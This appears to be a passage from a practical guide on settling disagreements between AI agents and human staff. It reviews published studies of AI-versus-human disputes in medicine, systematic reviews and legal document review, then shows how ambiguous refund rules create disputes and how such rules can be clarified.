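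## What have reviews of disputed cases found?

In the published reviews described below, the AI's side won between 4% and 89% of the disputes. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers picked the disputes, what they counted as right and who judged.

### An urgent-care clinic in Los Angeles

The review most like the insurer's is *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025), by Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues. It compared an AI system's advice with physicians' decisions in 461 visits at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a clinic where patients see physicians by video.

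Before a visit, the patient answers about 25 questions in an app. Software from the company K Health combines the answers with the patient's medical record and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. The software uses machine-learning models and rules from medical guidelines, and is not a language-model agent. The physician then talks to the patient and makes the decisions.

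A visit counted as agreed only if the AI and the physician gave the same diagnostic group, drug and dose, types of laboratory test, and referrals. By this rule, they agreed on 262 visits (56.8%) and disagreed on 199.

Four experienced physicians adjudicated all 199 disputed visits and a random 85 of the agreed ones, and the researchers gave each of those 85 a weight of about 3.08. For each visit, two adjudicators independently read the patient's answers, a transcript of the video visit and both sets of decisions, then scored each side on a four-level scale. If their scores for either side were more than one level apart, a third adjudicator joined them to discuss the case, and each then recorded a final score.

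| Score | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's score was better than the physician's in 20.8% of visits, worse in 11.3%, and the same in 67.9%. The ties include the 9.6% of visits in which both fell short of optimal by the same amount.

These are shares of all visits, not of disputed visits. After weighting, the AI scored higher in about 96 visits and the physicians in about 52. Even if all of these visits were disputed, the AI scored higher in at most 48% of the 199 disputes and the physicians in at most 26%, so at least 26% were ties.

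The adjudicators gave reasons for 111 disputes in which the scores differed and at least one side's decision was inadequate or worse. The AI did better in 71 of them, mostly because the physician had skipped a needed test or treated without one, departed from guidelines, or not referred the patient for an in-person exam. In a few cases the physician had overlooked a warning sign, such as eye pain in a contact lens wearer.

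The physicians did better in the other 40. The AI had sent young, healthy patients with COVID-19 to the emergency department, or had relied on answers in the app that the patient later contradicted on video. Sometimes the physician could see that the AI's diagnosis was wrong, for example when a patient had a burst blood vessel in the eye.

The AI's lead also varied by complaint. For urinary symptoms, the AI did better in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%, and for vaginal symptoms each did better in 14.4%. Urinary visits were about a fifth of the total but accounted for roughly two thirds of the AI's net lead. In the remaining visits, the AI did better in about 16% and the physicians in 12%.

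### How much bias would it take to erase the lead?

The two sides would be level if 22 of the AI's 96 wins, a little under a quarter, had gone to the physician instead. Several features of the study could have produced an error of this size.

K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the data and took part in the adjudication. Cedars-Sinai and K Health have a joint venture for the clinic. Academics at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation, which offers some protection against bias. But the adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI, because it produced a structured list while the physicians wrote partly in free text. There was room for bias in their scores, since 114 of the 199 disputes needed a third adjudicator.

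The standard may also have helped the AI. "Optimal" required following medical guidelines, and K Health had built guideline rules into the software. The adjudicators allowed for circumstances such as a patient's travel plans, but the transcript would show a physician's sensible reason for departing from a guideline only if the physician had said it during the visit.

It is harder to tell which side benefited from the physicians' access to the AI's advice. They had to scroll down to see it, and nobody recorded whether they did. A physician who followed a good suggestion turned a would-be dispute into an agreement, which removed a case that would have been decided in the AI's favor. But a physician who read a suggestion and rejected it may have had a good reason, perhaps something visible on the video, which the adjudicators never saw. Zeltzer and colleagues consider their findings a conservative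 estimate of how much AI could improve care, which is plausible, but the study can't confirm it.

The selection of visits clearly favoured the AI. The researchers included only five groups of symptoms, chosen because earlier work had found the AI accurate on them. They then dropped 133 visits in which the software gave no advice because its estimate of urgency was too uncertain, although physicians still had to treat those patients. Excluding these visits, along with those that had incomplete records or were handled by other staff, reduced the sample from 1,023 visits to 461.

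The study is decent evidence that the AI catches tests and referrals that busy physicians skip, since anyone can check those against a guideline, but much weaker evidence that it was ten points better overall.

### Doctronic and its single reviewer

In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025) studied Doctronic, a system that uses over 100 language-model agents to interview a patient by chat and write a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. In 500 consecutive urgent-care encounters, a clinician received a copy of the AI's note and then saw the same patient by video, so the note could have influenced the clinician's decisions.

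A language model judged that the AI's and the clinician's leading diagnoses matched in 405 of 500 encounters, or 81%. One physician reviewed 97 pairs counted as mismatches, although these figures leave only 95. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9, and could not decide in 17. In the remaining 36, both had made the same diagnosis in different words, for example "viral infection" and "viral pharyngitis".

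More than a third of the supposed disputes came from a bad matching rule. Excluding these cases raises the agreement rate to about 88% and leaves 61 disputes. Of those, 57% were decided in the AI's favor and 15% in the clinician's, while 28% had no verdict. A company should have someone read a few dozen "disputed" cases before sending the rest to an expensive adjudicator.

In one published example, a woman who had just finished antibiotics for a urinary infection had pain in her side. The AI listed kidney stones and a kidney infection as possible causes and proposed urine tests and a scan. The clinician wrote "flank pain" and advised ibuprofen and watching for warning signs. The reviewer preferred the AI's note, which seems fair.

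In the other example, a woman had a sore throat, and the AI's first diagnosis was a viral infection. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had been diagnosed with strep a few days earlier, and treated the woman for strep. The AI's note does not mention the daughter. The reviewer rated neither note as superior, but "different information" would have been a more useful verdict, because the remedy is for the AI to ask whether anyone at home is ill.

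Hayat and colleagues abandoned blinding because the reviewer learned to recognise the AI's notes within a few pairs. All of them own shares in Doctronic. They acknowledge that their results measure agreement rather than accuracy, and that reading the AI's note first may have drawn clinicians towards its diagnosis. Because the 35-to-9 result comes from one unblinded reviewer, it is best treated as a reason to run a more rigorous review.

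### Breast screening, where the adjudicators could be checked

Most reviews have no independent way to check their adjudicators' decisions. Reviews of breast screening are an exception, because a cancer that everyone missed usually causes symptoms later or turns up at the next screening.

In the NHS breast screening programme, two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, and some centres arbitrate every recall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if Google's AI replaced the second reader. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and 39 months of follow-up. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They were not blinded, because they could see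 the AI's marks on the images.

Arbitrators reviewed 3,124 women without cancer whom the AI had recalled, and correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of them. They also overruled its recall of 93 women who did have cancer, so 96% of their decisions to overrule an AI recall were correct.

That record is less impressive than it sounds, because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall. The original screening found 13 of the 93 cancers. Another 28 were found between screenings and 52 at the next one, so the AI had flagged 80 women long before their diagnosis.

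The effect is clearest for cancers found only after the original screening, where the AI could have helped most. Before arbitration, the AI or the first human reader had flagged 124 of these, compared with 51 for two human readers. After arbitration, the totals were 31 and 21, so the arbitrators had removed most of the AI's advantage.

The arbitrators' decisions were understandable. The AI could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones, whereas the arbitrators had earlier images for three quarters of the 93 women. An area that has not changed in three years may look harmless. The AI's marks were also unreliable. For 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location experts had recorded, the AI had marked only the wrong places. An arbitrator who examined those places could correctly find nothing there and still miss the cancer. The agent that refused the coffee grinder as a final-sale item presents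 the same difficulty.

The arbitrators were also confident, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed these mistakes. They were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with the AI as second reader.

Overall, the AI and one reader found 356 of 723 cancers after arbitration, and two readers found 347. The two approaches recalled similar numbers of healthy women, and Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader was no worse than the usual practice, within their preset margin. Arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, but total reading time fell by about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, also found 60% more arbitration readings but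 32% less total reading time.

The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI in live screening to flag mammograms for an additional human review. The AI flagged 1,345 cases. Senior readers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. In over half of the additional reviews, the readers dismissed the AI's flag after looking at earlier mammograms.

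The AI lost 96% of disputes but found 11 additional cancers. The researchers also simulated a stricter setting, which would have flagged 896 cases, led to 45 recalls and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The AI's share of wins would have risen from 4.1% to 5.0% only because it raised fewer doubtful cases. An insurer that uses an agent to look for rare fraud should also expect the agent to lose most disputes, and should judge it by the fraud it finds and the time the reviews take.

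### Eleven rib fractures

*Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow run in which an AI system examined X-rays from the emergency department of a Taipei hospital for three months in 2023.

The researchers treated the radiologists' written reports as correct. Across 20,908 visits, the AI and the radiologists both reported a fracture in 431, only the radiologists did in 148, and only the AI did in 1,357. By that standard, about three out of four fractures the AI reported were false positives.

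But radiologists often miss broken ribs on ordinary X-rays. The researchers therefore picked 11 visits in which only the AI had reported a fracture and the patient also had a CT scan, which shows ribs much more clearly. The scans confirmed a fracture in 7. The other 4 were false alarms caused by the edge of a shoulder blade, a bra clasp, a marker on a chest tube and a noisy image.

A CT scan is better evidence than another opinion, but 7 out of 11 is not an estimate of how often the AI was right, because the researchers chose the cases partly for their clinical interest and physicians don't order CT scans at random. If the same 64% held for all 1,357 visits, the radiologists would have missed about 860 fractures while finding 579. The scans establish only that the AI was right in at least 7 of those visits and wrong in at least 4. Nobody checked the 148 fractures that only the radiologists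 had reported in the same way.

Huang and colleagues used the 11 cases as illustrations and did not change the answer key or the AI's accuracy figures. They were right, because correcting the key only where the AI claimed a fracture would have been discrepant resolution. Having a panel of radiologists judge a random sample of perhaps 100 AI-only alarms would have been much more informative than 11 memorable cases.

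### When the humans judge their own decisions

A systematic review summarises all the research on a question. Reviewers start by reading hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies might belong. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers' choices with those of inexpensive language models in six software engineering reviews. The researchers and the models screened the same papers independently, and the researchers then looked for the cause of each disagreement.

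Their table lists 108 disagreements:

- In 67, they blamed the model, for example because it had mistaken research on testing AI for research on using AI to test software.
- In 36, the cause was an unclear term, an abstract with too little information, or the way the researchers had told the models to combine the criteria.
- In 5, the researchers had made the mistake, although the evidence for one of these was inconclusive.

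One of the human mistakes was obvious. Two researchers were looking for papers on time pressure in software work, and both overlooked a paper on time pressure and improvisation in a software team. Both models included it.

Five out of 108 is a very low rate of human error, and the method helps explain it. The researchers' own decisions were the answer key, and the researchers who had made them helped investigate the disagreements. The investigators counted a human error when the model's explanation changed their minds. In two of the six reviews, only one researcher had done the screening, so no colleague could challenge the choices. The study describes well how models go wrong, but an independent panel would probably have found more than five human errors.

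*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which tested a system called otto-SR, reports larger counts of human mistakes. In screening 32,357 citations, otto-SR found 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, and graduate-level researchers found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the studies that did not belong. The answer key was the original review authors' decisions after reading the full papers, a stronger standard than decisions based on abstracts alone.

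The system was also more accurate at extracting data from papers (93.1% against 79.7%). Adjudicators who did not know the source built the answer key for that test by reviewing the original data.

The researchers then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for its careful reviews of medical evidence. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and two people checked every discrepancy. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. After the corrections, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. If careful reviewers miss eligible studies, the original decisions used as the answer key in the screening test probably contain omissions too, and some of otto-SR's apparent false alarms in that test may have been correct.

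### Difference of opinion or human error?

Lawyers faced this question well before language models. Each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's relevant documents, and reviewers may have to read many thousands of emails to find them. Two reviewers often disagree about whether the same email is relevant. Adjudicating these disagreements is useful only if relevance is more than a matter of taste.

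*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) studied disputes from a 2009 research competition in searching legal documents. Law students and contract attorneys had labelled 49,285 documents as relevant or not relevant to one of seven requests. The teams could appeal any label they disagreed with, and a senior lawyer for each request ruled on the appeals. The teams appealed 2,976 labels and won 89% of those appeals.

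Grossman and Cormack found that few of the overturned labels were borderline, although they had expected most to be. One of them reread samples of the documents and judged whether a reasonable person could defend either answer. In nearly 90%, only the senior lawyer's answer was defensible. The senior lawyer was clearly wrong in about 5%, and about 5% were arguable.

The examples make the result easy to believe. One request was for anything about destroying documents, and a reviewer had rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". Another request was for anything about fantasy football, and a reviewer had rejected a message asking a colleague to pay $80 for it. A later journal article on the same competition, *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, also attributes inconsistent labels largely to human error.

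The 89% overstates how often the reviewers were wrong in disputes generally, because the teams chose what to appeal and had little reason to appeal cases they expected to lose. The first-pass reviewers also worked through about 7,000 documents per request, whereas the senior lawyers could concentrate on the few that the teams had challenged, so the study partly measured the benefit of a second look.

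Even the senior lawyers were not fully consistent. Grossman, the senior lawyer for the request about destroying documents, reconsidered ten of her rulings that Cormack had questioned, without seeing her earlier answers. She repeated five, reversed three and found two arguable.

In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017), the adjudicator and the employee were the same person. Roger Christman, an archivist for the state of Virginia, had sorted 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. More than two years later, he judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his first decisions, and contradicted himself on 901. He then judged those a third time, also blind, to settle which decision was right.

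The sample was not a simple random one, so 901 out of 2,798 is not his overall error rate. Judged by his own final verdicts, software trained on his decisions would have let him find as many of the right emails, with fewer wrong ones, while reading far fewer emails overall. An employee can therefore judge their own work fairly if the review is blind and enough time has passed. A small company with no spare specialist could try this.

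### The results side by side

The table below shows who won the disputes in each study. "Neither" covers ties, cases without a verdict and cases where the criteria or the available information were at fault. The results for the eye clinic in Münster come from the blind review by Rothaus and colleagues.

| Study | Disputes | Who judged | Blind? | AI won | Human won | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
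| Zeltzer and colleagues | 199 urgent-care visits | Two or three physicians per visit | No | at most 48% | at most 26% | at least 26% |
| Hayat and colleagues | 61 urgent-care diagnoses | One physician | No | 57% | 15% | 28% |
| Rothaus and colleagues | 72 eye-injection decisions | Three senior specialists | Yes | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* | 1,345 mammograms flagged by AI | Senior readers | No | 4% | 96% | 0% |
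| Huang and colleagues | 11 hand-picked X-ray cases | CT scan | Not stated | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Mäntylä and colleagues | 108 research abstracts | The researchers themselves | No | 5% | 62% | 33% |
| Grossman and Cormack | 2,976 appealed legal documents | Senior lawyers | Not stated | 89% (competing teams) | 11% | 0% |

The otto-SR results don't fit the table because they are accuracy rates and totals, not disputes won. The arbitrations by Warren and colleagues don't fit either, because one of the two centres also arbitrated recalls that both readers agreed on.

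Adding up the rows doesn't give a meaningful win rate. The AI's side won about 60% of all the disputes, counting 96 wins for the AI at Cedars-Sinai, and 12% if the legal documents are excluded. Neither figure describes any real agent, because the first depends mostly on which labels the legal teams appealed and the second on how readily a breast-screening system raised an alarm.

Even the two urgent-care studies define a dispute differently. At Cedars-Sinai, a different dose of the same drug counted as a dispute, while Doctronic's researchers compared only the leading diagnosis. The share of disputes an agent wins also doesn't show how often it disagrees with human workers. An agent that wins 30% of its disputes but disagrees on only 1% of cases may be far safer than one that wins 55% and disagrees on 40%.

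None of the rows in the table covers an ordinary business decision. Wang's home-care review comes closer, but it compared two models with each other. Ramp described its approvers' leniency but didn't publish counts.

The people who judge a dispute often have an interest in the result. K Health employees helped judge the company's software, and Doctronic shareholders reported on Doctronic. Judges can also have an interest in favouring the humans, as when Mäntylä and colleagues investigated disputes over their own decisions. The one clearly blind review in the table went heavily against the AI, but a single study can't show how much blinding changed the result.

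Summaries can skew a result further in the AI's favor. The abstract of the Doctronic study describes the diagnoses as "equivalent in the remaining cases", although the reviewer could not reach a verdict in 17 of them. The first abstract of the otto-SR study, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), claimed "superhuman performance", while the revised abstract claims only "high performance". Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* acknowledges that arbitration filters out false alarms, but highlights cancers on which specialists overruled the AI and which "would have otherwise gone undetected". At most 80 of the 93 would have gone undetected, because ordinary screening had already found the other 13.

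Selective publication could mislead readers even if every study were blind and honest. Suppose ten vendors each have an agent exactly as good as the staff it works beside, and each has 100 disputes adjudicated with no ties. On average, the best of the ten results will show the agent winning about 58% of disputes by luck alone. If only that vendor publishes, readers will see a modest but convincing lead that is due to chance. A company can protect itself by asking a vendor for all its reviews, including unpublished ones, and by deciding before its own shadow run to report the result whichever side wins.

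## What if the rule is unclear or employees apply it differently?

In abstract screening, Mäntylä and colleagues traced a third of the disagreements to causes such as unclear terms rather than to a wrong decision by either side. Refund rules have unclear terms too. If an adjudicator still has to decide which side was wrong, the company will correct an agent or retrain an employee whose reading of the rule was reasonable, and the same dispute will recur.

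An ambiguous rule and inconsistent practice look alike in the log of a shadow run, but either can occur without the other. Employees may decide similar cases differently under a clear rule, for example if half the team missed the email announcing it. A rule's ambiguity can also go unnoticed for years because the whole team reads it the same way, until an agent reads it differently.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement among people and language models that label AI output as safe or unsafe. Labellers may misunderstand the task and need training, the policy may be ambiguous and need rewriting, or labellers may hold different values, which calls for discussion. Majority voting, the usual way to settle such disagreements, treats all three alike. If an ambiguous policy causes a dispute on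 a support desk, a two-to-one vote of adjudicators closes the ticket but leaves the policy's wording unchanged.

### Five tests

The quickest test is to ask each side for its reasons, but Oesterling and colleagues caution that people and language models often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. It is more reliable to have the case decided again under controlled conditions:

1. Send the ticket to several employees, who decide separately and see no earlier decision.
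2. Return it to the original employee a few weeks later, with the old decision removed.
3. Run the agent on the same records several times.
4. Give it to two or three independent adjudicators, who may answer that the rule does not settle the case.
5. Reword the rule in each of the competing senses, and have both sides decide again.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Everyone else disagrees with the employee, who decides differently the second time | A slip by the employee |
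| Everyone else disagrees with the agent, which repeats its answer on every run | A systematic error by the agent, or a gap in its records |
| The agent's answer changes between runs, but people agree | An unstable agent |
| Employees split and repeat their own answers, but adjudicators agree | Inconsistent practice under a clear rule |
| Employees and adjudicators both split over the same words | An ambiguous rule |
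| Adjudicators find both decisions wrong, each under a different rule | Two rules that conflict |
| Employees agree, but adjudicators using the written rule agree on the opposite | An unwritten convention or a shared mistake |
| Both sides change their answers to match each new wording | Wording that caused the dispute |
| Rewording changes nothing | Missing facts, habit or different views of what is fair |

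One dissenting employee is very weak evidence that a rule is ambiguous. Suppose a rule is clear and five employees each apply it correctly 90% of the time, making independent mistakes. Exactly one will dissent on about 33% of tickets. If the rule is ambiguous and each employee has a 60% chance of reading it one way, exactly one will dissent on about 34%. A three-to-two split is much stronger evidence of ambiguity, since it occurs on 8% of tickets under the clear rule and 58% under the ambiguous one. Even then, the company should test several tickets that involve the same clause.

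Disagreement between an agent and an employee can be a sign that people would disagree too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three people and 13 language models labeled texts from 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. In the seven studies where people agreed more, when two of the people agreed, a model matched the third on about 89% of texts. When those two disagreed, it matched the third on about 66%.

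Nakamura and colleagues also tested rewording the instructions for one set of texts, with clearer definitions and an explanation of how to handle mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These people were the researchers themselves, who had helped write the new instructions and had seen the texts before. But several models without that advantage also reached between 0.54 and 0.64 agreement with the people, so much of the gain probably came from the wording. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

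Careful adjudicators can still disagree about how a rule applies. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three language models judge whether 5,000 chatbot responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules. For example, one judge accepted an explanation of how banks assess loans as education, while another objected that it lacked the disclaimer needed for financial advice. A third vote would decide that case, but whether such explanations need a disclaimer would remain unsettled for similar cases.

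### Thirty days from when?

Another invented online shop has the rule "Items may be returned within 30 days", but nobody has written down when the 30 days start. In a shadow run of 2,000 tickets, the agent and the employees disagree on 120. For each disagreement, the adjudicators have to cite the words that the decision depends on. A coordinator sorts these citations and finds that 48 of the 120 are to "within 30 days".

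The log shows that the agent counts from the order date, while most employees count from delivery. If a parcel took $d$ days to arrive and the customer writes $t$ days after ordering, the two readings give different answers only when

$$30 < t \le 30 + d.$$

For a parcel that took five days, that means days 31 to 35. If the missing start date is the cause, nearly all the disputes should fall inside this window, and they do:

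| | Tickets | Disputes over "within 30 days" |
|---|---|---|
| The two readings conflict | 60 | 44 |
| Both readings give the same answer | 1,940 | 4 |

The four disputes outside the window were ordinary mistakes in reading dates. In the 16 agreed tickets inside the window, the employee also counted from the order date and refused the refund. Most of the team would have refunded those 16 customers, and the shop would have missed these refusals if it had looked only at disputed cases.

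The shop now runs the tests on ten of the 60 tickets. Three of the five employees count from delivery and two from the order date, and all five count the same way when retested a month later. The agent counts from the order date on every run, and the two adjudicators disagree with each other. Everyone applies their own reading consistently, so carelessness does not explain the dispute.

Finally, the shop tries two new wordings. The agent and the employees approve almost all 60 requests when the wording is "within 30 days of delivery" and refuse almost all of them when it is "within 30 days of ordering". The agent can evidently apply either rule. If it had kept refusing requests under the delivery wording, the agent would have been at fault.

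Whether the agent or the employees did better also depends on the missing start date. In the other 76 disputes, the agent was right in 30 and the employee in 46. If the 30 days run from the order, the agent is also right in the 44 ambiguous disputes and leads by 1.4 percentage points over all 2,000 tickets. If they run from delivery, the agent trails by 3.0 points. Nakamura and colleagues similarly recommend counting all ambiguous texts one way, then all the other way, and reporting the range. When the range includes zero, as it does here, the shop cannot tell who did better until someone decides what the rule means.

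To fix the rule, the shop has to say both when the 30 days start and what must happen within them. A customer might write to the shop on day 29 and post the parcel on day 31, and it might reach the warehouse on day 36.

### DRIP-R and a real return policy

For *DRIP-R* (2026), Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, two of whom work for Amazon, built test cases from this kind of wording in Amazon's public return policy. A language model searched the policy for ambiguities, and two people checked its findings. For example, the policy requires items to be in "original or unused condition" without defining it. It also lists tags, hygiene seals and original packaging without specifying whether an item missing one of them gets a reduced refund or none.

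A model then wrote 500 return requests that depend on such ambiguities, and the researchers kept 40. In one, a customer whom Amazon has already warned about frequent returns wants to send back headphones tested for two hours, a charger used once and an unopened laptop cover. The researchers paired each request with ten customer personalities, giving 400 scenarios. One language model played the customer and another played the service agent, which could look up orders and had to end with an outcome such as a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal or a referral to a person.

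Four models served as agents: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% they reached four different ones. Outcomes also often varied when the same model ran again. Each model ran three times on 98 of the scenarios, and two runs of the same model matched between 28.6% of the time (gpt-oss-120b) and 69.5% (GPT-4.1). Switching models changed the outcome even more often, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreeing on only 21.1% of scenarios.

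People also found the policy unclear. Three annotators looked at ten of the requests and ticked every outcome a service agent might plausibly choose. They found an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes per request and disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten. This is good evidence that the policy leaves room for interpretation, but it does not show how often real service staff, who have to choose a single outcome, would differ.

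The 4.2% doesn't estimate how often agents would agree on ordinary returns either, because the researchers favored requests with inconsistent outcomes. They ran 60 candidate requests three times each, then kept the 35 whose outcomes varied and only five whose outcomes didn't. The simulated customer also behaved differently from run to run, so some of the variation came from the conversation rather than the policy.

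A second test used simpler airline requests with a policy based on Ryanair's. GPT-4.1 changed its outcome between runs in 16 of 100 scenarios, and GPT-5 did so in 46. Merging outcome labels that meant nearly the same thing cut GPT-5's count to 23, so half of its apparent changes came from the matching rule. The same was true of some of Doctronic's apparent disputes.

Borkakoty and colleagues also tested possible fixes by running the agents on 80 scenarios with the original policy, with added text that clarified it, and with a hard instruction that dictated the result. The clarified policy had the best average score on every measure of quality. The hard instruction scored lower because it sometimes forced outcomes that contradicted the agent's own reasoning. An AI judge gave these scores, and the researchers did not report whether the four models agreed more often once the policy was clear.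 The experiment therefore supports explaining a rule to an agent over dictating results, but it doesn't show that clarification ends disputes.

### Disputes that discussion cannot settle

Disputes that adjudicators can't settle by talking tend to have recognisable causes. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. One was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic. The other was to decide, using a written definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

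The researchers put workers who disagreed into small groups, which discussed the case by text chat in two rounds. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". The third option meant nobody had to give in just to end the discussion.

Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. The odds of agreement were about three quarters lower if all members blamed a fuzzy definition than if none did. However, the workers named these causes after the discussion, so some groups may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree.

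Discussion made workers more accurate on sentences with known answers. Workers who only reconsidered their answers, or only learned that others disagreed, did not measurably improve, though these comparison groups were small (24 and 26 people). In groups of three, the original majority prevailed only about half the time, so dissenters were not simply being outvoted.

A support desk can adopt the third option and ask anyone who chooses it to give a reason. If the reason is "contradictory evidence", someone should look for more facts, for instance by asking the customer for a photograph, while "fuzzy definition" means that the rule needs to be clarified. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), participants end their discussion of a disputed case by writing a guideline for similar cases, instead of only a verdict on that case.

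### Repairing the rule

For several years, AI developers have used disagreements to fix written rules. In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels them from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers. The experts study the discrepancies, ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarify the policy and repeat the process. OpenAI said this cut the time for policy changes from months to hours, but did not report how many discrepancies came from unclear wording.

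A company with a shadow run can add its employees' decisions and proceed like this:

1. Group the disputes by the clause that the adjudicators cited, and start with the clause that causes the most disputes or costs the most money.
2. Show the rule's owner, such as the head of customer policy, a few tickets with both readings but without saying which side chose which. The owner decides what the rule means and why.
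3. Record the ruling with its date, the reason and example tickets on either side of the line.
4. Have the agent and the employees decide fresh tickets under the new wording, including some on which the old readings would have conflicted.

The recorded ruling works as a precedent. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that courts follow earlier rulings partly to keep later decisions predictable, and that training AI systems on written principles has no comparable safeguard. They found that, across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, rewriting ambiguous rules made a panel's judgements more consistent, and so did adding instructions on how to interpret the rules.

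Step 4 needs fresh tickets because employees may remember the ruling on the old ones. About fifty are enough to begin with. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used roughly that many pilot samples to find missing rules before the main labelling began. The disagreements that remained were concentrated in boundary cases. Nakamura and colleagues suggest revising until clearer instructions no longer reduce disagreement. At that point the owner can leave the remaining cases to staff discretion or name one person to decide them.

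Ramp lets a dispute over a single expense lead to a change in the policy. Ramp's *Update your policy on the fly during expense review* describes what happens when an approver overrules Ramp's agent, either by approving an expense the agent marked as outside the policy or by rejecting one it marked as within it. Ramp asks for the reason, and one of the choices is "Policy is wrong". The approver then sees a suggested edit to the policy. Administrators can apply the edit immediately or save it for later. Other reviewers can only propose it to an administrator, and the option to propose edits is still in early access.

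The approval or rejection goes ahead either way, so nobody waits for a reimbursement while the finance team discusses the wording. When an edit is applied, the agent re-evaluates up to 200 outstanding transactions.

This records the problem while the approver still remembers the case, and it distinguishes an agent's misapplication of the policy from a flaw in the policy itself. But a single expense prompts the edit, whereas the shop needed dozens of tickets to see what was wrong with its 30-day rule. An administrator who wants to approve a colleague's dinner can also immediately change the rule to allow it. Requiring a second person's consent, and showing how the new wording would have changed decisions on last month's expenses, would reduce both risks.

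### Is habitual leniency an error?

Suppose the shop settles on 30 days from delivery. Over the next few months it receives 40 requests on days 31 to 33. The employees approve 34 of them, and the agent refuses all 40. The wording is now clear, so the dispute is about whether staff may depart from it, much as Ramp's lenient approvers did with expenses.

There are good reasons to call the 34 approvals errors. Nobody with authority over the budget agreed to them, and customers who read the rule and gave up on day 31 got nothing. Leniency may also favour customers who insist. In *DRIP-R*, simulated customers with more extraverted or neurotic personalities got slightly more favourable outcomes, while more agreeable ones did slightly worse. The correlations were tiny (about 0.11 at most) and AI agents made the decisions, but a support desk that rewards insistence would also treat its customers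 unfairly.

The employees also have a case. A manager may publish a 30-day limit so that staff can be generous on day 32 and still refuse someone who abuses the policy. Borkakoty et al. count such frontline discretion among the safeguards that organisations have developed for cases where their interests conflict with their customers'. He et al. note that lawmakers sometimes choose broad standards over rigid rules so that the law can adapt to circumstances they can't foresee. If the head of support has seen these refunds in every monthly report for three years and never objected, it is hard to argue that the employees are breaking the shop's policy.

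The shop can use the six refusals to decide between these views. If all six went to customers who had already returned several items that year, the staff are applying a sensible rule that nobody has written down. The shop can also ask each employee separately what the limit is. Answers ranging from two days to two weeks would point to personal habits.

Even a consistent habit should probably count as policy only if the rule's owner knows what it costs and is willing to put it in writing. Until then, the adjudicator should count the 34 disputes for neither side. The owner could put the extra three days in an internal guideline, which the agent could follow too. Publishing them might lead customers to start asking on day 36. However, customers who believe the published limit would still lose out under an internal guideline. Whether that matters more than flexibility is a question of fairness,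 which adding more adjudicators would not settle.

The company also needs to decide how lenient the agent should be. Borkakoty and colleagues gave their agents different service styles, and in all four models the "direct" style refused most often and the "very helpful" style least often. This is unsurprising, since the very helpful style explicitly allowed bending small rules. But a company that tells its agent to be warm and accommodating may be changing its refund policy without realising it.

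### Rewriting the rule to suit the agent

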